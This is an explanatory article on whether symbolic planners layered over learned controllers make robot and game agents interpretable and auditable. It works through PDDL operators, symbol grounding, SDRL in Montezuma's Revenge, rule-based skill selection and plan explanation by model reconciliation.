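# Do symbolic planners make learned controllers easier to understand and audit?

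## Symbolic planners, learned skills and what a reader wants to see

A two-level system is a robot or game-playing program that splits its decisions between a symbolic planner and a set of learned controllers. The planner works with short yes-or-no statements about the world, such as "the door is closed", and searches for a sequence of steps that leads from the current situation to a goal. The controllers, usually neural networks, carry out these steps one after another by turning camera images, joint angles or screen pixels into motor commands or button presses.

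Symbolic planners and learned skills both predate deep learning's success. Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson published STRIPS, the ancestor of most planning notations, in 1971, and *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) gave reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) a general account of a reusable skill. One reason to combine the two is that learners with only raw sensor data fail at long tasks. In the first room of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player must fetch a key and open a door, which takes more than 200 joystick commands even in the best play, and a standard deep-learning agent often scored zero there. Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *SDRL*, put a planner on top of such an agent and had it learn the room in pieces. Researchers are still studying designs of this type, as in *Bilevel Planning with Learned Symbolic Abstractions from Interaction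 Data* (2026).

The other attraction of a symbolic planner is that people can read its plans, because a plan is a handful of named steps rather than a very large table of numbers like a neural network. How much a person learns about the robot from those steps depends on how the steps connect to the network's numbers.

### The robot, the key and the door

*From Skills to Symbols* (Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez, 2018) opens with a robot that must get a key and use it on a lock. The paper describes this task in a small grid, in a much larger grid, and with a real robot that has cameras and an arm. The three versions get steadily harder for a learner that works with raw movements. But once the robot has skills for approaching the key, picking it up, approaching the lock and turning the key, all three become the same problem, and four yes-or-no facts are enough to plan in any of them.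 The difficulty now lies in building the skills. This robot, with a door added behind the lock, will be the running example.

The robot's lowest level is a policy, or controller. Sutton and colleagues define a policy as a mapping π : S × A → [0,1] that gives the probability of taking each available action in A from each state in S. For the robot, a state is a long list of sensor values and an action is a set of motor commands, updated many times a second. No part of the policy has to correspond to "key" or "door".

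A skill consists of a policy π, an initiation set I and a termination condition β. Reinforcement learning researchers call this an option and write it ⟨I, π, β⟩. The initiation set contains the low-level states from which the skill can run. The termination condition gives, for every state, the probability that the skill stops there. In one example from Sutton and colleagues, the policy is for reaching for, grasping and turning a door knob, the termination condition is for recognising that the door has opened, and the initiation set contains only states in which a door is present. To run a skill, the robot checks that its current state is in I and then takes an action selected by π. After each action, it either stops, with the probability β gives for the new state, or takes another action.

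Under this definition, a skill can stop without succeeding. Its termination condition can also fire because something unexpected has pushed the robot out of the region where its policy applies, and designers often add a time limit, so the end of a door-opening skill doesn't guarantee that the door is open. The initiation set, which contains the states from which a skill can start, is seldom something a person can look up. Konidaris and colleagues assume that a robot can test whether its current state is in the set, but has no list of all the states in it. The planner needs a description of the set, which the skill doesn't provide.

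### Operators and plans

The planner's vocabulary consists of propositions, each of them true or false at any moment. Five will do here:

- AtHook: the robot is at the hook where the key hangs
- HasKey: the robot is holding the key
- AtDoor: the robot is in front of the door
- DoorUnlocked
- DoorClosed

A symbolic state is the list of propositions that the planner treats as true. With five propositions, the planner can represent only thirty-two states.

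An operator is the planner's description of a skill. It has preconditions, which must hold before the skill runs, and effects, which are the propositions that the skill will make true or false. Here is the one for opening the door:

```
operator OpenDoor
  precondition:  AtDoor, DoorUnlocked, DoorClosed
  effect+:       (none)
  effect-:       DoorClosed
```

It follows the version in *From Skills to Symbols*, with AtDoor added because this robot has to travel. Applying an operator is simple bookkeeping. If s is the current symbolic state, the next one is

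s′ = (s − effect⁻) ∪ effect⁺,

that is, strike out the negative effects and write in the positive ones. Suppose the planner's list reads {AtDoor, HasKey, DoorUnlocked, DoorClosed}. All three preconditions are on it, so the operator applies. Striking out DoorClosed leaves {AtDoor, HasKey, DoorUnlocked}, and a door that is not closed is open.

Planners usually take their operators in a standard notation, the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998), in *PDDL*, wrote its early manual for a planning competition, with the aim of expressing the "physics" of a domain and leaving out any advice on how to search. In PDDL the same operator takes a parameter, so that one description covers every door in the building:

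```
(:action open-door
  :parameters (?d - door)
  :precondition (and (at-door ?d) (unlocked ?d) (closed ?d))
  :effect (not (closed ?d)))
```

A predicate is a proposition with a slot in it, such as (closed ?d). The manual also specifies that if an operator's effects do not mention a predicate, the planner treats its truth value as unchanged. If an arm knocks over a vase while reaching for the handle, and the operator's effects do not mention the vase, the symbolic state still lists it as standing. Similarly, according to *Writing Planning Domains and Problems in PDDL*, a beginner's guide to the notation, any fact missing from the description of the initial state is false by definition, even if nobody has checked it.

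With four more operators of the same kind, the planner can find this plan from a start at which only DoorClosed holds:

| Step | Needs | Changes | Symbolic state afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoToHook | nothing | adds AtHook, removes AtDoor | AtHook, DoorClosed |
| PickUpKey | AtHook | adds HasKey | AtHook, HasKey, DoorClosed |
| GoToDoor | nothing | adds AtDoor, removes AtHook | AtDoor, HasKey, DoorClosed |
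| UnlockDoor | AtDoor, HasKey | adds DoorUnlocked | AtDoor, HasKey, DoorUnlocked, DoorClosed |
| OpenDoor | AtDoor, DoorUnlocked, DoorClosed | removes DoorClosed | AtDoor, HasKey, DoorUnlocked |

Readers can follow this table without knowing what a neural network is. It doesn't specify the route across the room, the grip, the force or the speed.

### What a symbol stands for

The robot has no sensor for DoorClosed. It has a camera that delivers pixel values, and somebody, or some learning algorithm, must decide that open versus closed is a distinction worth making and where the boundary lies. Does a door that stands a centimetre ajar count as closed? Konidaris and colleagues describe such distinctions as an "invented abstraction" that the designer lays over the robot's sensor data, and they give an exact definition of what a symbol is. A propositional symbol is the name for a test τ and for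 the set of low-level states that pass it:

Z = { s ∈ S : τ(s) = True }.

Z is the symbol's grounding set and τ is its grounding classifier. In the paper's example, AtTable13 is only a label whose meaning is the set of all situations in which the robot counts as being at that table, or equivalently the program the robot can run in any situation to check whether it is there. Logical operations on symbols correspond to operations on their grounding sets. "AtDoor and HasKey" stands for the states in both sets, "or" for the union of the sets, and "not" for every state outside a set.

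So every symbol in the table of steps depends on a classifier. PDDL predicates have, in the guide's words, "no intrinsic meaning". If an engineer replaced DoorClosed with Q7 throughout, the planner would return the same plan. A human reader interprets DoorClosed using what they know about doors, but the planner doesn't check whether the classifier's output matches that interpretation. A system can even follow all its rules and reach the right results with symbols that stand for the wrong things, a failure researchers call a reasoning shortcut.

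The classifiers can be written by hand or learned from data. Lyu and colleagues assume that one is already available. For Montezuma's Revenge they wrote code that locates the player's figure and other objects on the screen, and they suggest that a perception module can tell whether the figure has picked up the key by checking whether their bounding boxes overlap. This test works in the game because the figure picks up the key by touching it. In a kitchen, the same test would wrongly report that a robot had picked up a key when it had only reached past it. Konidaris and colleagues instead had a mobile robot learn its own symbols from point clouds, map positions and joint angles. One of these symbols turned out to indicate that a cupboard door was open, which the robot needed to know to tell whether it could pick up a bottle inside.

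Recent systems use language models to name skills. In *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Qin and colleagues, 2026), a mapping function turns raw states into propositions, and a language model then labels each skill from the change it produces. For example, it labels a skill that changes "has coffee" to "has delivered coffee" as act(coffee, office). The label is sensible, but the model uses only the propositions before and after, not the motion in between, so a mistake in the mapping function carries over into the label. *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm* (Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2021) argues more generally that any learned grounding will be "noisy at best".

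### What people mean by "interpretable" and "auditable"

Researchers often describe two-level systems as interpretable, but they can mean several different things by the word. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that machine learning papers claimed interpretability without defining it. Lipton separated transparency, which concerns how a model works, from after-the-fact explanation, which may be useful without revealing how the model works. Transparency can mean that a person can follow the whole model at once, or only that they can understand each part, or only that the training procedure is known to be well behaved. Lipton was writing about models that classify and predict, but one warning applies directly to planners. A long enough list of rules can be harder to understand than a compact neural network, so a planner with five hundred operators may be hard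 to follow even if each operator is readable.

Transparency also depends on who is asking. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a draft engineering standard that scores a system's transparency separately for users, bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators and lawyers, because a good score for one group doesn't imply a good score for another. For a robot with a planner, these groups have five demands.

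At a minimum, a reader wants to read the intended steps. The table above meets this need, provided the reader has access to the plan and the names are well chosen.

Predicting a robot's next act is hard because most people near it see only its movements. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018), in *Explicability?*, distinguish an explicable plan, which is close to what an observer would expect given the goal, from a predictable one, which leaves the observer little doubt about what comes next. If two identical keys hang at equal distances from a robot, fetching either would look reasonable, but an observer could not tell in advance which one it will fetch. They call behaviour legible if it reveals which goal the robot is pursuing. Users may also want predictions about situations that have not arisen, and the draft standard, at its highest defined level, calls for a robot that can answer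 "what would you do if … ?"

People also want to know why the robot did not do something else. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, collected 168 questions from 15 participants about plans in three scenarios, and 151 of them had the form "why A rather than B?" The most common type, with 75 questions, asked why a step was in the plan at all. The study was small, and its participants were looking at plans, so someone standing next to a moving arm might ask other things. The researchers turn each question into a constraint, plan again and let the person compare the results, which suits a planner well. If someone asks why the robot fetches the key instead of going straight to the door, the planner searches again with PickUpKey forbidden. It finds no plan, which is an exact answer about the operators, since UnlockDoor needs HasKey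 and no other operator supplies it.

The remaining two demands are what people usually mean by "auditable". A certifier wants to check the system before use. At a minimum, the draft standard requires documents showing how the maker verified and validated the system. At higher levels it may also require source code, test materials and, for systems that learn, details of the training data. With a planner, unlike with a bare network, the certifier can establish by exhaustive search that no plan from the given start opens the door without the key. The search covers only the planner's model, however, so the robot might still be able to open the door by leaning on it. *Constructing Symbolic Representations for High-Level Planning* (Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez, 2014) showed that symbols for skills' preconditions and effects are both necessary and sufficient for such a model to support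 high-level planning.

An investigator wants to trace a failure after it has happened. For investigators, the draft standard starts with a recording of the scene, then adds a time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and motor outputs, then a log of high-level decisions, and finally the reasons for them. Winfield and colleagues note that logging reasons requires access to the inside of the control system, which a robot's ordinary interface doesn't normally give. A two-level system can readily take these reasons from its plan, which gives each step's preconditions and position. But a log entry showing that OpenDoor began with DoorUnlocked true records only the classifier's output, which may not match the actual state of the lock.

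### Three links between the plan and the world

All five demands depend on the same three links. The first, from sensor data to symbol, is the grounding classifier, which may mark HasKey as true whether the gripper is holding the key or only the ribbon it hung from. The second, from operator to skill, is the claim that the skill can start wherever the preconditions hold and will bring about the effects. UnlockDoor may work when the robot faces the lock squarely and fail when GoToDoor has left it half a metre to one side, though AtDoor is true in both cases. The third, from skill to motion, is the controller, which determines how the arm moves to the handle and what it touches on the way.

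These links depend on each other. Lyu and colleagues build each skill from a pair of symbolic states. The skill may start in any sensor state that the classifier matches to the earlier symbolic state, it stops when the classifier matches the later one, and the network earns a reward for getting there. The classifier therefore determines both what the network learns and what state the planner receives. If the test for HasKey is wrong, training will produce a controller that satisfies the wrong test. Their system also treats a skill as reliable once it succeeds in at least 90 per cent of its last 100 attempts, so an operator may list its effect as certain even though the skill behind it fails one time in ten.

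Researchers disagree about how much symbolic planners help people understand robots. Lyu and colleagues argue that a symbolic planner makes behaviour readable by design, and they call their system "interpretable by construction". Kambhampati and colleagues argue that an agent needs symbols to explain things to people and take their advice, whatever it uses internally. A third view is that the learned controller determines what the robot does, so someone has to examine the controller itself. The disagreement depends on whether the planner's operators describe skills accurately, whether symbols mean what their names suggest, whether people understand and predict these systems any better, and whether an auditor can detect and locate a fault.

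## The view that a symbolic planner makes behaviour readable by design

People usually explain a neural network's behaviour afterwards by fitting a simpler account to what it did, and they cannot be sure that the account matches what happened inside the network. Supporters of symbolic planners hope to avoid this problem. Suppose the robot with the key and the door can move only by running the next skill in its plan. UnlockDoor is then in the plan before the arm moves and causes the movement, so someone who reads the plan can see the cause of the robot's next action. Lyu and colleagues take this position, calling the readability of a planning agent "well guaranteed" because the planner applies known search methods to rules that people can read.

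If symbols cause a robot's behaviour, changing a symbol should change what the robot does. *What Makes a Good Symbol for Hybrid Discrete-Continuous Planning?* (2026) reports a test of this. Each symbol in its system stands for a region of possible control commands, so fixing the symbol's value confines the robot to that region. In one task, the experimenters fixed the symbol to choose which side of an obstacle the robot would pass. The robot completed the task every time, and it kept to the chosen side in 94 per cent of runs for one side and in all runs for the other. In another task, the choice was between pushing an object from the inside or the outside, and the robot followed it in 75 and 81 per cent of runs for the two options. An algorithm had found the regions, and a vision-language model (a network that describes images in words) labelled them only later, from videos, so symbols can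 evidently control behaviour whether or not their labels are right.

The argument holds only if the agent has no way to act except through the named skills, and if whatever chooses between those skills works in terms a person can follow. Systems with a symbolic level vary widely in how far they meet these conditions.

### How SDRL divides the work

Lyu and colleagues built symbolic deep reinforcement learning (SDRL) from a planner, a set of controllers and a meta-controller. The planner proposes a sequence of subtasks, which the controllers learn by trial and error, guided by rewards. The meta-controller scores how well each subtask is going, and the planner uses these scores to search for a better sequence.

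The planner starts from an expert's rules, written in a notation similar to PDDL, about what each subtask needs and what it changes. Nobody gives it a goal such as "open the door". Its goal is to beat its own last plan, Π:

quality > quality(Π), where quality(Π) = Σ ρ(sᵢ, aᵢ).

The sum runs over the steps of the plan, and ρ(s, a) is the average gain that the system has learned to expect from subtask a in symbolic state s. Every ρ starts very high, so early plans tend to include subtasks the system has not tried yet.

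With a goal like this, the plan can change in ways nobody asked for, but the change is easy to see. In one test, a simulated taxi on a five-by-five grid earned 50 points for delivering a passenger and 10 for collecting a coupon, and the delivery reward fell by 5 points with each new task. For the first seven tasks, SDRL learned to collect the coupon and then deliver the passenger. From the eighth, when a delivery earned 15 points or less, it collected only the coupon. Anyone reading the plan would notice that the drop-off was gone and could find the reason in the ρ values. An earlier planner with a fixed goal of delivering the passenger never changed its plan.

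Each step of a plan leads from one symbolic state, s, to another, s′, and this pair defines a skill. If F is the grounding function, which reports whether a screen image x matches a symbolic state, the skill's initiation set and termination condition are:

I = { x : F(s, x) = true }

β(x) = 1 if F(s′, x) = true, and 0 otherwise.

The network only has to learn the policy in between. Its inner reward is a fixed bonus φ when β(x) = 1 and the game's own reward otherwise. In Montezuma's Revenge the bonus was 1, with −1 for losing a life. The network therefore gets feedback after every subtask, even before the game awards any points.

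The meta-controller enforces the 90 per cent threshold for a reliable skill with an outer reward. If ε is a subtask's recent success rate, the reward for choosing subtask g in symbolic state s is

−ψ if ε < 0.9, and r(s, g) if ε ≥ 0.9,

where ψ is a large penalty and r(s, g) is the reward that the game pays during the subtask. In Montezuma's Revenge Lyu and colleagues set ψ to 100 and charged 10 for each reliable subtask, which favours short plans. These rewards update ρ, the planner searches again, and the loop ends when it finds no better plan. The final plan is then provably the best one available, provided that the meta-controller's learning has converged. The proof covers only the symbolic level, where each network appears as nothing more than a score.

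### Thirteen subtasks in Montezuma's Revenge

For the first room of the game, the expert's rules named six locations. Moves between them, with or without the key, gave 13 subtasks:

| No. | Subtask | Holding the key? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | middle platform to lower right ladder | no | in final plan |
| 2 | lower right ladder to lower left ladder | no | in final plan |
| 3 | lower left ladder to key | no | in final plan |
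| 4 | key to lower left ladder | yes | in final plan |
| 5 | lower left ladder to lower right ladder | either | in final plan |
| 6 | lower right ladder to middle platform | either | in final plan |
| 7 | middle platform to right door | yes | in final plan |
| 8 | lower right ladder to left of the skull | either | reached 90%, then fell to 0 |
| 9 | left of the skull to key | either | learned, not used |
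| 10 | middle platform to right door | no | learned, not used |
| 11 | lower right ladder to key | either | not learned |
| 12 | key to lower right ladder | yes | not learned |
| 13 | lower right ladder to right door | yes | not learned |

Lyu and colleagues ran SDRL ten times. After about half a million samples, it combined subtasks 1 to 3 and fetched the key. At about 1.5 million, it reached the room's maximum of 400 points, with all seven subtasks in the plan succeeding every time. The comparison system, hDQN, which also has two levels but chooses its subtasks with a neural network, did not reach 400 reliably by 2.5 million samples. The planner may not explain the whole difference, since Lyu and colleagues attribute part of SDRL's steadier learning to subtasks that are easier to learn.

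A reader can learn a good deal from the table. The player's character climbs down to the key, goes back the way it came and heads for the door. It has also learned to walk to the door without the key, a useless subtask that the planner leaves out. Longer moves, such as going straight from the lower right ladder to the door, were too hard.

Subtask 8 shows what the table can and can't explain. Together with subtask 9, it would have given a second route to the key, past the rotating skull, with no more steps than the first. Its controller reached a 90 per cent success rate but quickly dropped to zero, and the meta-controller's penalty then ruled it out. A reader who asks why the figure doesn't go past the skull can correctly learn that the system has no working skill for the first leg. Explaining why the skill stopped working requires looking at the network. Lyu and colleagues attribute the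 failure to the instability of deep Q-learning, the method that trains the controllers. The rules can't explain it, because the rule for subtask 8 was the same before and after the collapse. The original table even lists subtask 8 among the learned policies.

People supplied most of what makes this table readable. An expert wrote the rules and named the locations, and the researchers wrote F by hand. Lyu and colleagues consider this effort modest. They want the rules to be coarse so that the agent can adapt, and they describe the effort of building an accurate symbolic model as "neither necessary nor useful". That may be right for a learner, which can correct a coarse rule by trial and error, but someone who relies on the rules to predict the agent can't correct them this way. The researchers measured data efficiency but not readability. They called interpretability "a qualitative metric"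 and left readers to judge it from the figures.

### Learning the operators

Hand-written rules restrict the approach to tasks that somebody has already analysed, so later researchers had their systems learn the rules. Zhuo, Deng and colleagues (2021), in *Creativity of AI*, let an agent act at random until its symbolic state changed, and recorded the state before, s₁, and the state after, s₂. Each pair yields an operator by subtraction:

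effect⁺ = s₂ − s₁, effect⁻ = s₁ − s₂.

The precondition is the whole of s₁, so an operator applies only when every fact has the same truth value it had in s₁. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent built eleven operators this way and reached 400 points after 0.7 million samples, while SDRL needed more than 1.5 million. Much of the difference comes from reuse. Operators with the same effect share a controller, so the agent's practice at walking to the door without the key still helped once it had the key.

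These operators are harder to read than ones an expert would write. Because the precondition copies the whole earlier state, the operator for walking from the middle ladder to the right ladder requires the key to be in the room, although the key has nothing to do with walking there. The walk from the right ladder to the left one appears twice, once with the key and once without. The system names its operators by number. In a second game, set in an office, act1 means delivering coffee in the first task, delivering mail in the second and fetching mail in the third. Zhuo and colleagues themselves wrote the descriptions beside the numbers, and they mistakenly describe act1 in Montezuma's Revenge as the move to the right door, when the operator printed under that name ends at the right ladder. Their system still needed people to supply the propositions and the function that detects them.

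Xu and Fekri (2021), in *Interpretable Model-based Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning using Inductive Logic Programming*, obtained cleaner rules. Inductive logic programming searches for general rules that cover the positive examples and exclude the negative ones. Their robot explores a grid of sixteen rooms, where coloured locks block some of the corridors and the keys lie in other rooms. The search begins with the most general rule possible, that a robot in room X that tries to reach room Y will get there. When an attempt fails although a rule predicted success, the method adds conditions until the rule no longer covers the failure. The system ended up with these preconditions:

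```
ReachRoom(Y) ← CurAct(X,Y), Connect(X,Y)
ReachRoom(Y) ← CurAct(X,Y), Lock(X,Y,C), hasKeyColor(C)
```

The robot can reach the next room if an open corridor leads there, or if the lock has colour C and the robot has the key of colour C. The second condition is the precondition of UnlockDoor for every door and colour at once. In another task, the robot had to visit coloured circles in an order that nobody had written into it. A reader could find this order in the rules the robot learned, which allowed yellow only after red and black only after grey.

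Xu and Fekri reported a gain in data efficiency of about 40 per cent over an ordinary two-level learner and 30 per cent over SDRL, after removing SDRL's hand-written knowledge of state changes. They describe interpretability as "automatically given" by the rules, but tested only efficiency and generalisation. The rules describe only what will follow from a choice. Q-learning makes the choice by ranking options by their learned values, with some random picks during training. A reader can therefore work out from the rules that the red lock needs the red key, but not which room the robot will try next.

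By 2026 a model could write the entire symbolic description. *PDDL-ART* (Kamale and Berenson, 2026) gives a vision-language model one demonstration of a task, a short verbal description of it, and the names of the available actions and objects. The model invents predicates and writes the operators, the initial state and the goal in PDDL. A parser then checks the syntax, a planner looks for a plan, and the model compares the initial state with the first image and the plan with the verbal description. The robot then runs the plan, and the model compares each precondition and effect in this run with the matching moment in the demonstration. Any error goes back to the model for correction.

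The oil-change task shows why the checks matter. The oil cap is screwed on at both the start and the end, so if the goal mentions only a fastened cap, the initial state already satisfies it and the planner returns an empty plan. To describe the task properly, the model has to invent a predicate for a cap that has been open at least once.

On six simulated tasks in engine maintenance and cooking preparation, with ten trials each, the plans matched the demonstrated task in 93.3 per cent of trials. The best baseline, a vision-language model that wrote the list of actions directly, reached 78.3 per cent. This baseline was a neural planner rather than a neural controller, and its list is as easy to read as a PDDL plan, although PDDL adds a stated reason for each step. The intermediate results also show that a valid, readable plan can be for the wrong task. Before the robot ran anything, the system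 found a plan in 96.7 per cent of trials, but the plan matched the demonstration in only 76.7 per cent. For the oil change, the figures were 90 and 30 per cent. Running the plans closed most of this gap, though Kamale and Berenson warn that the model can misjudge a predicate and introduce errors into a correct description.

### Steering a neural policy at run time

A planner can use a readable vocabulary without performing worse. *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) describes a system that plans how to move blocks by predicting the outcome of each candidate skill. With symbolic labels for the skills, the system solved 93 to 96 per cent of tasks that needed up to six skills. With learned codes instead, its success rate fell from 79 per cent on one-skill tasks to 5 per cent on six-skill tasks. Planning one motor command at a time solved only 1 per cent of one-skill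 tasks. The labelled version also used human knowledge, in the form of preconditions and effects, and its performance fell more than that of the other versions when this knowledge was removed.

The readable level can also do without a planner. Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making*, describe NEXUS, in which a short list of rules picks a neural skill at every step of a game. In Seaquest the player steers a submarine, shoots enemies and rescues divers before the oxygen runs out. The rules amount to this:

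1. If oxygen is low or all the divers are on board, surface.
2. Otherwise, if an enemy is close, fight.
3. Otherwise, if a diver is available, rescue the diver.
4. Otherwise, fight.

A language model can draft such rules from the game's manual, and people then check and adjust them. NEXUS needs 4 rules and 3 checks per decision, while an earlier system that applied logical rules to single actions needed 16 rules and an average of almost 24 checks per decision for the same game. These counts measure the length of the rules, and Emunds and colleagues leave a user study to future work.

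In this version exactly one rule accounts for each choice, so a reader knows that a submarine low on oxygen will run its surfacing skill whatever else is going on. Unlike a plan, however, the rules don't give a sequence of future steps. A second version keeps the rules but lets a network choose when several apply. Its rules always permit fighting, so a reader can no longer be sure that a submarine low on oxygen won't fight. In one scene with an enemy and a diver nearby, this agent chose to fight, and the researchers could only say that this was "likely" because the diver was near the enemy.

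In most cases NEXUS scored at least as well as purely neural agents, and it rescued more divers in Seaquest. Both rule-based versions improved when the experimenters removed all the enemies from Seaquest, a change that makes the game easier for a person. A third version, which had similar skills but used a neural network instead of rules, coped less well with such changes, so the rules probably account for much of the difference. All the agents received object positions directly from the game rather than working them out from the screen.

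Emunds and colleagues describe the rules as the most transparent part of their system, followed by the skills' reward functions, which people can read as code and which define what each skill is for. They do not claim to explain the choice of actions within a skill, which "remains neural".

Robots that follow written instructions now have symbolic plans too. *NS-VLA* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a vision-language-action model, a single network that turns camera images and an instruction into arm movements. A fixed grammar splits the instruction into steps of seven kinds, such as pick, place and close. A pointer marks the current step, and the system adds that step's wording to the network's input. The pointer moves on when a learned classifier labels the step complete, but for picking and placing the gripper must also satisfy a simple rule. For "pick", the last command must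 have closed the gripper and the fingers must still be some distance apart, which means they are holding something, though not necessarily the right thing.

The baseline below is the same underlying network without the symbolic parts. Each system learned from five demonstrations per task in LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks.

| Test | With symbolic plan (% success) | Without (% success) |
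|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, average | 76.5 | 71.2 |
| LIBERO, long tasks | 42.0 | 29.3 |
| LIBERO-Plus (altered lighting, wording, camera and so on) | 51.8 | 45.4 |
| Real robot arm, 100 trials each | 60 | 40 |

The margin on long tasks is uncertain because the plain network's results varied widely across three training runs, averaging 29.5 per cent with a standard deviation of 25.6.

This robot is a much weaker example than SDRL of a plan causing behaviour. The network still receives the full instruction, and the current step is only an extra phrase. When Zhu and colleagues trained the network with the plan but removed the plan at run time, success on long tasks fell only from 40.6 to 38.0 per cent. Most of the benefit seems to come from training on demonstrations cut into steps.

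In one of their examples, the instruction asked the robot to put a bowl in a drawer and make sure that the drawer was closed. The grammar turned this into a plan with a pick and a place, but no step for closing the drawer. The robot completed the task anyway. This does show robustness to wording, as the researchers say, but someone reading the plan would have expected the drawer to stay open. The pointer is also an imperfect guide. Only 68.2 per cent of its advances came at roughly the right time, meaning that the simulator registered the completed step no more than three short bursts of movement later. Without the gripper rule, the figure was 23.2 per cent.

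### Symbols that fade after training

Other systems use symbols to train an agent that later runs without them. Murari, Veronese and Meli (2026), in *Sample-efficient Neuro-symbolic Proximal Policy Optimization*, use a grid-world version of the key and the door. One of their rules recommends opening a door if it is locked and the agent carries a key of the same colour. Their method, H-PPO-Product, multiplies the network's probability for any recommended action by 1 + λε, then rescales all the probabilities to sum to one. The constant λ, at most 1, represents trust in the rules, and ε shrinks to zero during training. If the network gives opening the door a 10 per cent chance and the rules recommend no other action, the rule raises this to about 18 per cent at full strength (λε = 1). Once ε reaches zero, the rule no longer changes the network's probabilities.

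The rules helped. In the largest grid with four keys, only H-PPO-Product came close to the best possible score, using rules that the researchers had derived from a small grid with one key. The method deliberately fades out the rules' influence during training to limit the harm that a bad rule can do, and Murari and colleagues write that the agent "progressively ignores the symbolic policy". A finished agent may well have learned to use keys as the rule recommends, but it has no plan, so trying a locked door without a key would not be a departure from one.

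Ye, Chau and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Deep Reinforcement Learning using Pretraining with Logical Options*, use logical rules only in the first stage of training. The rules choose among ready-made skills, such as climbing up, while a neural network learns alongside them. The network then plays and keeps learning without the rules. One reason for dropping them is that reasoning with rules at every step slows an agent down.

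The method was tested on Kangaroo, a game in which the player should climb to a young kangaroo at the top but can also earn points by punching enemies lower down. Three standard neural agents never reached the second floor. When two of these types of agent were pretrained with the rules, they reached the fourth floor in every run. An agent that used only the rules to choose among the ready-made skills did so in 30 per cent of runs.

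NEXUS and this system share several researchers, so the same group has built agents of both kinds. In the rule-based version of NEXUS, a reader can trace the choice of skill to a rule. In the pretrained Kangaroo system, no rule determines what the agents do. They reach the fourth floor more than three times as often as their rules did, so they must be doing something that the rules do not describe. People can still talk about such an agent in terms of ladders and enemies, but they would be fitting an explanation to its behaviour afterwards.

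## The view that symbols are for explaining, whatever the controller uses inside

An agent like the pretrained Kangaroo player follows no readable rules after training. Kambhampati and colleagues would still want it to explain its choices in terms of ladders and enemies, and they want designers to build that ability whether or not the network uses such symbols internally. They leave open whether machines need symbols for their own reasoning.

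Kambhampati and colleagues first consider the alternatives to symbols. People could learn to read the network's internal representations, but this would mean adapting to our machines. People and machines could also exchange raw data, such as videos, recorded movements and highlighted regions of an image. Someone who asked why the robot went for the key would then get a video of it doing so and have to work out the reason alone. The researchers think this takes too much mental effort for any task with many explicit steps. They point out that people coin words even for physical skills, as basketball players do for their moves.

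The symbols also have to be ones that people already understand. A machine invents abstractions to make its own planning or learning more efficient, and nothing makes those abstractions match human words. Kambhampati and colleagues cite the symbols learned by Konidaris and colleagues' method as an example that may make no sense to people. The cupboard-door symbol shows that a learned symbol can match a human word, but the method doesn't aim for this.

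On this view, a symbolic planner is neither necessary nor sufficient for making a robot understandable. A planner whose propositions are named Q1 to Q500 doesn't help people understand the robot, but a good explanation module could, even if the controller is only a neural network.

### Explanation as a correction to what someone believes

The content an explanation needs depends on what the listener already believes. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) defines explanation on this basis. The robot plans with a model Mᴿ, made up of its operators, starting state and goal. A person watching has their own idea of that model, Mᴴ. If the robot's plan is optimal in Mᴿ but not in Mᴴ, it looks odd to that person. A complete explanation is a set of corrections to Mᴴ that makes the plan optimal there too.

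Their example is a mobile robot called Fetch, which must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple over. To carry a block across a room, it picks up the block, tucks its arm, moves and puts the block down. Someone who doesn't know about the toppling would leave out the tucking step. To understand the plan, they need only one correction, which is that a tucked arm is a precondition for moving.

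This shortest explanation leaves the person partly wrong. Moving also requires a lowered torso, and the robot's tuck operator lowers it, but the person knows neither fact. If they later learn that the torso must be down, the plan will look faulty again because they don't know that tucking the arm lowers it. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation monotonic if no further correction can invalidate it. To be monotonic, this explanation needs a second correction, that tucking also lowers the torso. There may also be several equally short explanations, and *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) notes that users value some corrections more than others that are equivalent in theory.

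The definition assumes that the robot knows Mᴴ and that the person can plan as well as the planner. Later researchers have tried to drop the first assumption. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) points out that users of an assistive robot can't be expected to write out their whole mental model. Its robot passes the user's question to a language model, which predicts where the two models differ, including on the starting situation. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (2025) allows corrections to both models, since the person may know something that the robot's PDDL model lacks. Requiring optimal plans is another difficulty. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) notes that for systems that mix discrete steps with continuous quantities, as many robots do,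 optimal planning is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case.

Krarup and colleagues avoid the need for Mᴴ by turning the person's question into a constraint. But their method, like the original form of reconciliation, requires the robot to have operators, and a robot with only a neural network has none.

### Finding the missing precondition

*Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) showed how to build the missing operators on demand. The agent can be a neural network or any other program, with a model of its task that people can't read, such as a simulator. The method requires only the ability to try actions in that model and observe the results. It treats the person's model as empty and adds only the part needed to answer their question.

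The person first supplies a list of concepts, such as "on a ladder", with examples of states where each one holds and states where it doesn't. The system trains a classifier for each concept and adds the concept's negation to the list. It can then turn any simulator state into a list of propositions.

The agent presents its plan, and the person proposes an alternative, called a foil. The system runs the foil in its simulator. If the foil is at least as good as the plan, the agent can adopt it. Otherwise, the foil either fails at some step or has a higher plan cost.

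Suppose it fails when the agent tries action a in state s_fail. The possible explanations are the concepts that are absent from s_fail. The system wanders at random from states along the plan and the foil, and tries a in each new state s. Whenever a works, it keeps only the candidates that hold there:

H ← H ∩ C(s),

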